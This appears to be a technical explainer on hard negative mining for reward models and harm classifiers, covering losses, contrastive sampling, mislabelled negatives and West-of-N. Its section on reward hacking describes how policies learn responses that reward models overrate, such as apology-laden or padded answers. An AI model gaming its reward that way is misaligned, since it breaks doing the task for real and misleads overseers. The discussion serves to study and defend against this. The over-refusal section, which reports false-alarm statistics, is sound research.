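# Hard negative mining with self-generated samples for reward models and harm classifiers

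## Reward models, harm classifiers and the examples they learn from

Hard negative mining is a way of choosing training data for a model that separates good examples from bad ones. Developers look for counterexamples that the current model gets wrong, or nearly gets wrong, and train on those rather than on a random selection. The technique predates today's language models, and developers now use it to train the reward models that score a chatbot's answers and the harm classifiers that flag dangerous text. Language models now write many of the counterexamples, which makes them easy to produce in large numbers but makes it harder to be sure that each one is labelled correctly.

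### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One response gives six minutes and another gives sixteen. A working reward model might score the first at 1.4 and the second at −0.6.

The main use of these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards responses that score higher. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also lists selecting training data and moderating a chatbot's outputs while it is running. Reward models can also choose among finished answers, as in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes N responses to one prompt and the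 user sees only the top-scoring one. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as simple and competitive, but notes that it takes a lot of computation to run.

Reward models usually learn from pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

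$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $r_\theta$ the reward model with trainable parameters $\theta$. The difference inside the brackets is the score gap. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts this gap into a probability that an annotator would pick $y^+$. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

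For the egg, the gap is 2.0, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the model ranked the two answers in the wrong order, with a gap of −2.0, the loss would be 2.13. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap therefore has a loss near zero, and training on it hardly changes the model.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both egg scores does not change it. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the score as an absolute measurement. The labels also have limits. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out that annotators work under time pressure with ambiguous instructions, that two reasonable annotators may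 disagree, and that some will reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. A reward model trained on such labels learns to favor confident answers too.

### Harm classifiers

A harm classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. It should label a question about how to kill a frozen program as harmless, and a request for help burning down a neighbour's garage as harmful.

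Developers can use such a classifier to check a chatbot's input or its output. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did both to protect Anthropic's Claude models. One classifier reads what the user sends, and another follows the response as it appears and cuts it off once the harm score passes a threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to hand flagged requests to a less capable model instead of blocking them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

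The usual training loss for a two-way classifier is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\big[\,c \log p_\phi(x) + (1-c)\log\big(1-p_\phi(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the text, $p_\phi(x)$ is the probability that the classifier with parameters $\phi$ assigns to "harmful", and $c$ is the correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. One of the two terms is always zero. If the classifier gives the garage request a probability of 0.97, the loss is 0.03. If it gives the frozen program example 0.70 because of the word "kill", the loss is 1.20.

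For their output classifier, Sharma and colleagues sum this loss over every prefix of a response, so the classifier learns to predict from the first words whether the full response will be harmful. Other guard models write the label as text instead of returning a number from a separate output layer.

### The decision boundary, and what random negatives do to it

A harm classifier blocks or permits a text by comparing the probability it assigns to harm with a threshold. Its decision boundary is the set of texts whose probability equals that threshold. A reward model has no fixed threshold, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful. Its boundary is the set of response pairs with equal scores, where the ranking flips.

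Training determines the boundary reliably only where there are examples near it. Suppose developers fill the rejected side of the egg data with answers to unrelated questions. A model that only checks whether the response mentions eggs can rank every pair correctly, and so can a model that also checks the number of minutes. Both reach nearly the same loss, so nothing in the data favours the second model, and the first may well give sixteen minutes the same score as six. A rejected answer identical to the good one except for the number would distinguish the two models.

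Harm classifiers have the same problem with vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an openly released guard model, gives arson as an example. Requests for help with arson share terms such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern" with questions from fire investigators and students of fire science. If the harmless examples in training are all recipes and homework, the terms alone predict the label perfectly, and a classifier that relies on them will block the investigators' and students' questions too. A surface feature that predicts the label in training but fails in use is called a shortcut.

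HaloGuard's developers responded by writing harmless prompts that lie close to each harmful category. These make up 47.9% of the model's roughly 1.26 million records. Another 35.0% are harmful prompts, and the remaining 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts unrelated to any particular danger. The developers kept the ordinary prompts to prevent mistakes on everyday requests, while those close to harmful categories prevent mistakes near the boundary. This is a design argument, and the proportions are not evidence for it. Earlier work cited in the HaloGuard report gives it some support. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) made small edits to documents that reversed their correct label. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited documents failed on the other set, which is a reason not to train on difficult examples alone.

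Random negatives can also help reward models. Bukharin and colleagues tried an existing method that pairs a response with random responses to other prompts, and found it effective. Pairs can also be too close. If one answer says six minutes and the other six and a half, annotators will disagree, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that labels on pairs that are too similar become noisy and expensive. Useful negatives are close to the boundary but still clearly on the wrong side of it.

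### Two confusing terms

"Negative" means different things for the two kinds of model. For a reward model, the negative is the response that should score lower, so a hard negative is a bad response that looks good. For a harm classifier, "positive" means that the classifier should flag the item, as in a medical test, so the negative is the harmless item. A hard negative is then a harmless prompt that looks harmful, such as the fire investigator's question. Harmful prompts in disguise, including jailbreaks written to get around safeguards, are hard positives for a classifier, although papers on adversarial training often discuss them together with hard negatives.

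"False negative" is more confusing, because it has two meanings and both appear in work on the same models. In classification, it means a harmful text that the classifier passed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses it this way, and uses "false positive" for a harmless request that the classifier flagged. In contrastive learning, which trains a model to place related items close together and unrelated items far apart, a false negative is an item that a person or sampling procedure has put among the negatives by mistake when it belongs with the positives. The egg data would contain one if a good answer, such as "about six minutes, a little longer for a large egg", had ended up on the rejected side.

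"False negative" can mean an error a classifier makes in use or, in contrastive learning, an error in the data before training starts. If a harmful prompt slips into the harmless training set, that data error teaches the classifier to let such prompts through, which produces more false negatives in use. It is clearer to call the error in the data a mislabelled negative, harmful text that gets through a missed harm, and harmless text that gets blocked a false alarm.

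### Reward hacking

Hard negatives are supposed to reduce reward hacking, in which the policy moves towards bad responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, defines hacking as optimisation that reaches a high learned reward without correspondingly high true usefulness, which nobody observes directly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the score rises while true preference falls. A policy whose answers stop improving while its score keeps rising would meet only the first definition.

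*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Bukharin and colleagues found that leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Excessive length and deferential formatting are more common examples, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists both among the traits that go along with high scores but do nothing for the task. It also describes a less visible problem that occurs when the scorer checks only the final answer. A lucky guess with invented reasoning then gets the same score as a sound derivation. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are one response to this problem.

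The Bradley-Terry loss constrains scores only on responses like the limited set that annotators compare, so scores on other responses can be almost anything. RLHF then trains the policy to produce whatever scores highest, which leads it to responses unlike any the annotators saw. The standard objective slows this drift by penalizing the policy for moving too far from the starting model. Averaging several reward models also slows it but, according to the studies that Bukharin and colleagues review, does not prevent it. Both measures leave the faulty scores in place, whereas a hard negative corrects the reward model itself. Once the apology-laden response appears as $y^-$ in a training pair, its high score produces a negative gap and a large loss.

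Ordinary accuracy tests may give little warning of reward hacking, because they use pairs much like the training data. In 2025, Bukharin and colleagues knew of only one reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness, which was to train a policy against it and see how long hacking took to appear.

### Over-refusal

The matching failure in harm classifiers is over-refusal, which means blocking harmless requests. Researchers often measure it with XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts containing alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.00% on XSTest for its guard model, which was trained on a different dataset. On WildJailbreak, a collection built around jailbreak-style prompts, the same model had a false-alarm rate of 9.05% and missed 3.30% of the harmful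 prompts. The measured over-refusal rate thus depends heavily on how closely the harmless test prompts resemble harmful ones.

Developers don't know the correct label of every request in live traffic, so they tend to report how often the system refuses. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, had refused far more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor system, also reports refusals, measured in the first week after deployment.

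Classifiers that rarely trigger overall can still flag many harmless questions in one subject. At launch, Claude Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic had set them to catch almost every biology question, including questions about lab results and symptoms. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%.

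The whole drop can't be credited to better examples, because the rules changed along with the data. Anthropic had deliberately drawn the original line broadly, and it still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, to keep a safety margin. Moving a threshold trades false alarms against missed harms. Hard negatives can help a classifier separate harmful from harmless requests better at any threshold, but they cannot remove false alarms that a developer has chosen to accept.

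### Where self-generated negatives come from

Pace and colleagues note that human preference data is expensive, slow to collect and noisy, which are the usual reasons for not relying on annotators to supply all the difficult examples. In RLHF, a reward model also has to score what the current policy writes, and old comparisons may contain nothing similar. Samples from the policy itself, known as on-policy samples, match its current output by construction. For harm classifiers, *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that collected moderation data reflects the labelling rules of whoever collected it, and that many synthetic safety datasets contain too few benign lookalikes.

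Developers generate negatives in four main ways:

- Ranked samples: the policy writes many responses to one prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the worst becomes the negative, as in the West-of-N method of Pace and colleagues.
- Edits: a language model takes a good response and changes something that matters, such as six minutes to sixteen, while leaving the style alone.
- Trained adversaries: reinforcement learning trains a second model to write bad responses that the reward model scores highly, as in the Adv-RM method of Bukharin and colleagues.
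- Prompts written from a policy text: a language model works from a written list of permitted and forbidden content and produces examples for both sides of the line, as in the constitutional classifiers of Sharma and colleagues.

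## How the difficulty of a negative changes what is learned

Hard negative mining began in computer vision, with programs that find faces or pedestrians in photographs. A face detector examines a photograph one small window at a time and decides whether each window contains a face. Almost all windows are negatives, meaning they contain no face, and most negatives are easy to reject because they show sky, grass or a bare wall. A random sample of negatives therefore contains few that could fool the detector, such as a round clock or the front of a car. To find more of these, developers trained a first detector on a random sample and then ran it on photographs with no faces, where every window it flagged was a mistake. They added these mistakes to the training negatives, retrained the detector, and repeated the process until few new mistakes turned up.

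The negatives in this loop get harder as the detector improves, because the current detector picks them. Their labels are also certain, since any detection in a photograph without faces is false. Later uses of the loop in other fields mostly lack certain labels, which is one reason a harder negative isn't always a better one.

### Negatives that are too hard

Face recognition asks whether two photographs show the same person. *FaceNet* (2015) describes a network that converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Training should put photographs of one person close together. It uses triplets, which consist of an anchor photograph $x^a$, a positive $x^p$ of the same person and a negative $x^n$ of somebody else. The loss for one triplet is

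$$\Big[\,\lVert f(x^a)-f(x^p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(x^a)-f(x^n)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\Big]_+$$

where $f$ is the network, $\alpha$ is a fixed margin, and the brackets with the plus sign turn any value below zero into zero. Once the stranger is farther away than the positive by at least the margin, the loss is zero and the triplet teaches the network nothing. Many of the possible triplets are like this, so FaceNet's developers had to look for hard ones.

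FaceNet's developers found some examples too hard and selected "semi-hard" negatives instead, according to *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020). *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) describes a semi-hard negative as one that is slightly farther from the anchor than the positive is. FaceNet needed batches of 1,800 images to find enough of them, and batches that large are hard to fit into GPU memory.

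When a batch contains only very hard negatives, a network can lower its loss by giving every photograph the same embedding, which makes it useless. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the squared distance from anchor to positive is 0.5. A negative at a squared distance of 0.9 gives a loss of 0, a semi-hard one at 0.6 gives 0.1, and a very hard one at 0.4 gives 0.3. If all the embeddings are the same, every distance is zero and every triplet has a loss of 0.2. This collapse lowers the loss on very hard negatives, which was above 0.2, but raises it on semi-hard negatives, which was below 0.2. A collapsed network also tends to stay collapsed, because the gradient of this loss is zero when all three embeddings coincide.

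Semi-hard negatives became common outside face recognition too. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) attributes a major part of its model's improvement to hard negatives, but uses only semi-hard ones. Mining them also took less computation, because the closest matches weren't needed and the search could be limited to one random slice of the data.

### Mining in search engines

Many search systems also use embeddings. A network embeds the query and every document, and the system returns the documents closest to the query. The negatives are documents that don't answer the query. Hard negatives go out of date quickly, because a document that the network wrongly places close to the query may be farther away after more training.

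*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020) introduced ANCE, which keeps refreshing the negatives. Training starts with negatives from BM25, an older word-matching method. After this warm-up, a recent copy of the network embeds the whole document collection, and each positive gets one negative drawn at random from the 200 documents nearest to the query. A separate process rebuilds the index of embeddings while training continues. Drawing from 200 documents rather than always taking the nearest makes the average negative somewhat easier.

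ANCE does not solve the labelling problem. A search dataset often marks one document as correct for each query, although others in the collection may answer it just as well. Those unmarked documents tend to score near the top, where mining looks for negatives. NV-Retriever, a method from 2024, deals with this by discarding candidates that score too close to the positive. *NV-Embed* (2024) gives the rule:

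$$\text{maximum negative score} = 0.95 \times \text{positive score}$$

If the marked document scores 0.80, the filter removes a candidate that scores 0.78 and can keep one that scores 0.74. It cannot distinguish an unlabeled good answer from a bad answer that looks good, so it removes some of both. NV-Embed used scores from a separate teacher model, so the negatives were hard for the teacher but not necessarily for the model being trained.

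Developers still use parts of these methods, which are several years old. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models that search images of document pages, applies the same 95% rule. *MagicSelector* (2026), from a team at the phone maker HONOR, trains a model to pick the right software tools for a request to a phone assistant, using a loop much like the one for face detectors. The first model trains on randomly chosen wrong tools. In every later round, the current retriever fetches likely candidates for each training request and the current model scores them. The developers then remove the tools marked as correct and use the highest-scoring of the rest as negatives for the next model. They call this self-distillation because each model acts as the teacher for a successor with the same architecture.

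The loop removes only the tools that the dataset marks as correct. One of the paper's examples has a tool for reminders and another for calendar events. If a user asks for a reminder about Wednesday's meeting and the dataset lists only the reminder tool, the calendar tool could become a hard negative even though it might also work. MagicSelector has no filter like NV-Retriever's to catch this.

On ToolBench, a collection of requests for real web services, the trained retriever ranked a correct tool first for 83.1% of requests on average, compared with 21.2% for the model it started from. But the developers did not report results for the same training with random negatives throughout, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from mining.

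### How much each pair counts

MagicSelector's first round uses the loss $-\log\sigma\big(s(q,t^+)-s(q,t^-)\big)$, where $s$ is the model's score for a tool $t$ given a request $q$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with tools in place of responses. The size of the update from each pair follows from the derivative of that loss. Write $\Delta$ for the score gap. Since the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$,

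$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big]=-\frac{\sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))}{\sigma(\Delta)}=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)=-\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and by the chain rule the gradient for a reward model is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^+)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^-)\big]$$

The square brackets contain the direction that raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, weights the pair. It equals the probability the model assigned to the annotator choosing the rejected response, so a pair gets more weight when the model gave its label a lower probability.

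| Score gap before any label error | Weight with the correct label | Weight with the label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The middle column shows why mining helps. In a batch of 100 pairs where 95 have a gap of 4 and five have a gap of 0.2, the five hard pairs supply 57% of the total weight. If all 100 had a gap of 0.2, the total weight would be about eleven times larger for the same amount of computation. The loss already gives hard pairs more weight, so mining mainly saves computation on pairs that contribute little.

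The right-hand column shows why caution is needed. If the model ranks a pair correctly by a gap of 4 but the label is reversed, the pair gets a weight of 0.982, about 55 times what it would get with the correct label, and the update moves the model in the wrong direction. This ratio is $e^{\Delta}$ for a gap of $\Delta$, so it is only 1.2 for a gap of 0.2. Label errors therefore do the most damage on the pairs that the model ranks correctly with the most confidence.

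A fairly small share of errors can therefore stop progress. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of some kind of pair has reversed labels and the model has no way to tell which. The average push on the gap is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

which is zero when $\Delta=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With 1.8% of labels reversed, the gap stops growing at 4. With 10% reversed it stops at 2.2, and with half reversed the model learns no preference at all. A large model may instead memorise the reversed pairs one by one, using irrelevant details to recognise them.

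The update depends on the difference in square brackets as well as the weight. Many reward models compute the score by applying a final linear layer to an internal representation of the text. For that layer, the difference is one response's representation minus the other's. Two answers that differ in a single digit may have nearly the same representation, and the update to that layer is then small even if the weight is 0.5. So a very close negative can be hard for the model and still change it little in one step.

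Harm classifiers behave similarly. The derivative of binary cross-entropy with respect to the classifier's output before the sigmoid is $p_\phi(x)-c$. If the classifier assigns a harm probability of 0.70 to a harmless question about killing a frozen program, that question has a weight of 0.70, while a recipe at 0.01 has a weight of 0.01. If the request for help burning down a garage, at 0.97, is mislabeled as harmless, its weight is 0.97 instead of 0.03.

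Large weights can cause problems even when the labels are correct. In *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021) trained a network similar to a reward model, which gives a document a single score for how well its sentences follow from each other. The positives were Wall Street Journal articles, and the negatives were the same articles with their sentences shuffled. For each article, they used a recent copy of the network to score 50 shuffled versions and trained on the five with the highest scores. They updated this copy every 200 steps.

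With the basic network, this made accuracy on held-out articles swing during training. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute the swings to the larger gradients of the hardest negatives, which lead to abrupt steps. Mislabelling is unlikely to be the main cause, since a shuffled article is almost always worse than the original. Memory limits also meant that each batch held only one article, so no others could average out a bad step, which may have made the swings worse.

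A second, slowly changing copy of the network and a store of 1,000 earlier negatives steadied the training. The complete system picked the sensible ending of a short story 74.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a version trained on five random negatives per article. But results varied by nearly three points between runs, and the two systems differed in more than their negatives. The evidence is more convincing for ranking a larger pool of shuffled versions, which improved results on all the test sets.

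### A dial for hardness

Taking the top five is an all-or-nothing way to choose negatives. Robinson and colleagues worked out a gradual one for contrastive learning. The usual loss there is InfoNCE, which compares one positive with many negatives:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/t}}{e^{s^+/t}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{s_i^-/t}}$$

Here $s^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the anchor's similarities to the positive and to the $i$-th negative, and $t$ is the temperature. The loss pushes down each negative's similarity in proportion to that negative's term divided by the denominator, so more similar negatives are pushed harder. With one negative and a temperature of 1, that fraction is $\sigma(-(s^+-s^-))$ and the loss is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss.

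In the standard set-up the negatives are random items from the training data. Robinson and colleagues replace this with a distribution that favours items similar to the anchor:

$$q_\beta(x^-)\;\propto\;e^{\beta\,s(x,\,x^-)}\;p(x^-)$$

The base rate $p(x^-)$ is how often $x^-$ occurs in the data, $s(x,x^-)$ is its similarity to the anchor $x$, and $\beta$ sets how hard the negatives are. If three equally common candidates have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, their shares of the negatives are as follows.

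| Similarity to the anchor | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 48% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 32% | 12% |
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 1% |

As $\beta$ grows without limit, only the most similar negative counts.

Nobody has labelled the data in this setting, so some of the "negatives" belong to the same class as the anchor. If the anchor is a photograph of a dog, random sampling will sometimes draw another dog. Robinson and colleagues correct for these hidden positives by subtracting their estimated contribution:

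$$q_\beta^-(x^-)=\frac{q_\beta(x^-)-\tau^+\,q_\beta^+(x^-)}{1-\tau^+}$$

Here $\tau^+$ is the chance that a random item shares the anchor's class, and $q_\beta^+$ is the hardness-weighted distribution of items that do. Without labels, developers have to guess or tune $\tau^+$, and they use altered copies of the anchor, such as a cropped or recoloured photograph, to stand in for other members of its class. The correction is therefore approximate. In practice, the method reweights the random negatives already in the batch rather than drawing new samples. This takes two extra lines of code and almost no computation.

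Robinson and colleagues tested the method mostly on images, using SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, as the baseline. They trained each network without labels and then measured how well a simple classifier could sort images using its embeddings. With 510 negatives per image, hard sampling raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on the STL10 dataset and by 3 points on CIFAR100. On tinyImageNet, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.0%, whereas correcting for hidden positives without hard sampling reached only 53.7%. On CIFAR10, accuracy rose slightly with few negatives, but the gain disappeared with more. Hard sampling also made training much faster, needing 60 passes through the data on STL10 to match what SimCLR reached in 400.

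Making negatives harder improved accuracy only up to a point. Among settings from $\beta=0$ to $\beta=6$, 0.5 gave the best accuracy, and at 6 the similarities of same-class and different-class pairs overlapped more than at the lower settings. On graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, 17 of the 24 settings tried did at least as well as the baseline. On sentence embeddings, hard sampling equalled or beat the baseline on five of six tasks, but the researchers had to leave out the correction for hidden positives because it caused numerical problems.

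The most informative experiment used real members of the anchor's class instead of altered copies, which made the correction far more accurate. Accuracy then rose steadily with $\beta$ until it levelled off. This suggests that mislabelled negatives, rather than difficulty itself, caused most of the harm at high $\beta$. The result is consistent with the instability that Jwalapuram and colleagues saw, because Robinson and colleagues only reweighted random batches, which contain few extreme cases, while the coherence scorer trained only on the top tenth of its candidates.

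### Why harder negatives are more often mislabelled

*Bayesian Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2024) illustrates the problem with a dog as the anchor. Training should push away a wolf, which is a hard negative, but not a second dog, which has been mislabelled as a negative. Both look like the anchor, so both get a large weight. In the table above, raising $\beta$ to 5 increases the weight on the candidate with similarity 0.9 from a third to 87%. That weight is most useful there if the candidate is the wolf, but if it is the second dog, most of the weight is now on a mislabelled negative.

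Mining with a better model increases the share of hard negatives that are mislabelled. Suppose the developers of a harm classifier collect 10,000 unlabelled prompts and treat them all as harmless, although 100 are harmful. A random sample would contain about 1% mislabelled negatives. The developers instead keep only the prompts that their current classifier flags. If it flags 80% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones, they keep 80 harmful and 99 harmless prompts, so 45% of their hard negatives are mislabelled. A later version flags 95% of the harmful prompts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. They then keep 95 harmful and about 10 harmless prompts, so about 91% are mislabelled. The share rises because the better classifier flags far fewer harmless prompts but still flags most of the harmful ones.

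This is an argument for making negatives less difficult as training goes on. For this reason, Robinson and colleagues tried lowering $\beta$ gradually to zero, and found that the final accuracy depended less on the starting value. But they report that gradually raising $\beta$ worked about as well, so the benefit may come from using a range of difficulties rather than from their order.

Developers can't simply avoid the hardest negatives either. *Hard Negative Sampling Strategies for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Tabassum, Eldardiry and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that the hardest 5% of negatives were both necessary and sufficient for high accuracy, but cautions that a few of the very hardest tend to share the anchor's class. Its method weights each negative by its similarity to the anchor, the model's uncertainty about it, and its average distance from the other negatives.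 The method includes distance because similarity alone can fill a batch with near copies of one example.

A simpler precaution is to keep some ordinary negatives in the training data. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) used artificial data whose underlying factors they knew. Further training on hard and ordinary negatives together made the embeddings recover those factors better. This measures how much information the embeddings keep, not accuracy on a task.

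### What carries over to reward models

The same gradient weights apply exactly to reward models. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) defines the contrastive loss for any function that scores a candidate against an input, not just similarity functions. When the input is a prompt and the candidates are one preferred and one rejected response, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. With several rejected responses, those with higher scores get larger gradient weights, as in InfoNCE.

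The sampling rule also works with the reward model's score in place of similarity. Developers could sample rejected responses in proportion to $e^{\beta r_\theta(x,y)}$ times the policy's probability of writing them. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the sampling probabilities, because the constant cancels when they are normalized.

NV-Retriever's percentage rule doesn't suit reward models, because adding a constant to every score can change which negatives it keeps. Suppose the rule keeps negatives that score below 95% of the preferred response's score. If the preferred response scores 1.4, the limit is 1.33, and a candidate negative that scores 1.2 is kept. Adding ten to both scores leaves the reward model's preferences unchanged but raises the limit to 10.83, so the same candidate, now at 11.2, is discarded. If the preferred response scores −1, the limit is −0.95,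 so the rule could keep a negative that scores higher than the preferred response. A rule for reward models would have to use the difference between the scores instead of their ratio.

Even then, a filter that accepts only negatives scoring below the preferred response would discard some of the most valuable ones. In reward hacking, bad responses score above good ones, so the filter would remove every such case from the training data. Search developers can use this rule because a document that outscores the marked answer is often a good answer too. For a reward model, a high-scoring "bad" response may be a good response with the wrong label or exactly the error that the developers are looking for. Developers can't distinguish these cases by score, so they need some other check on the label.

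The correction for hidden positives is also hard to transfer, because it relies on fixed classes and on one base rate $\tau^+$ for the whole dataset. Responses to a prompt differ in quality rather than falling into fixed classes, and the share of acceptable ones varies widely from prompt to prompt. A capable policy may answer the question about boiling an egg correctly 95 times out of 100 but a difficult proof only once. A random sample would be a poor negative for the egg question, because it is probably correct, but usually a safe one for the proof.

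Robinson and colleagues prove that, with the hardest possible true negatives, the best embedding places each class at a single point on a sphere and spreads these points as far apart as possible. This result does not apply to reward models, which give each response a single number rather than a position on a sphere. A reward model also does not need to separate two bad responses from each other. Its hard negatives are bad responses that score well, as an answer padded with apologies might, even if they don't resemble the preferred response.

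Reward models also avoid getting stuck in the way that a model trained with FaceNet's loss can. When a reward model has ranked a pair the wrong way round, giving both responses the same score reduces the loss. But the weight at a gap of zero is still 0.5, so training keeps pulling the scores apart as long as the model represents the two responses differently.

The sampling rule has a close relative in RLHF itself. If $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the policy that maximises the usual objective is

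$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\lambda}\;\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

This is the hardness-weighted distribution with $\beta=1/\lambda$, so a coefficient of 0.2 gives $\beta=5$. Real training only approximates this policy, but it still shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including bad ones that it overrates. The trained policy's samples contain more hard negatives than the starting model's, and also more good answers that a careless procedure could put on the rejected side.

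## Taking negatives from the model's own ranked answers

Developers often improve a policy by rejection sampling: they draw several answers to each prompt, keep the best one and fine-tune the policy on it. The discarded answers are a cheap source of negatives. The procedure has four steps:

1. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, scores each answer.
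3. Developers keep the highest-scoring answer as an example for the policy to imitate.
4. They pair it with one of the others, usually the lowest-scoring, and train a reward model or the policy on the pair.

No person reads the answers at any point, so the labels are only as good as the scorer.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each prompt and having a judge model grade them from 1 to 10. The developers paired the highest-graded answer with the lowest and used the pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For safety prompts, they kept a pair only if the top grade was above 3 and the two grades differed by at least 1.

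Those two conditions are useful because any ranking has a top and a bottom, even when all the answers are good or all are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that pairwise data teaches a reward model which of two answers is better, but not whether either is acceptable, so the best of N answers may still be unacceptable. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that best-of-N sampling let through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. They propose letting annotators reject all the answers, which gives the reward model's scores a fixed zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

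The bottom of the ranking has the opposite problem. If a policy answers the egg question correctly 95 times out of 100, all four samples will be correct 81% of the time, including the "rejected" one. The pair can still be valid, since the rejected answer only has to be worse than the other. But if the two differ only in trivial ways, the label reflects whichever answer the scorer happened to rate higher.

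Earlier systems differed mainly in who or what ranked the answers. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta repeatedly collected human comparisons of answers from the latest policy and updated the reward model with them. Statistical rejection sampling (RSO), also from 2023, uses a reward model to accept or discard samples so that the accepted ones roughly follow the exponentially weighted distribution that RLHF targets, and then builds pairs from them. Self-rewarding language models, from 2024, use a single model to write and grade answers, then train it on its best and worst answers. Both RSO and self-rewarding models use the pairs to train a policy.

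### West-of-N

Pace and colleagues use best and worst answers to train the reward model itself. One preference model, the teacher, labels data for the next one, the student. The method works as follows:

1. Train the teacher on existing preference pairs. It reads two answers side by side and outputs which is better.
2. For each prompt without labels, have the policy write N answers. The main experiments used N = 64.
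3. Use the teacher to find the best and worst of them.
4. Optionally, filter out doubtful pairs.
5. Train the student on equal shares of the original pairs and the new ones.

In symbols, the new pair for a prompt $x$ is the one that the teacher is most confident about:

$$(y^+,y^-)=\arg\max_{y_i,\,y_j}\;P_\theta(y_i\succ y_j\mid x)$$

where $P_\theta(y_i\succ y_j\mid x)$ is the teacher's probability that $y_i$ is the better answer.

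The teacher compares answers directly because models that do this tend to be more accurate than models that score each answer alone. The student has to score each answer alone because reinforcement learning needs one number per answer. Comparing every pair among 64 answers would take 2,016 comparisons, so Pace and colleagues run a tournament instead. The first round compares 32 random pairs. Later rounds compare the winners with each other until one is left, and do the same with the losers, for a total of 94 comparisons. The result is approximate because the teacher's preferences may be inconsistent. For example, it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

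There are two optional filters. One keeps only pairs for which the teacher's confidence is above a cut-off. The other adds up the policy's log-probabilities for the two answers and drops the pairs with the lowest totals, so that the training text stays close to what the policy usually generates. Pace and colleagues set both cut-offs using performance on validation data.

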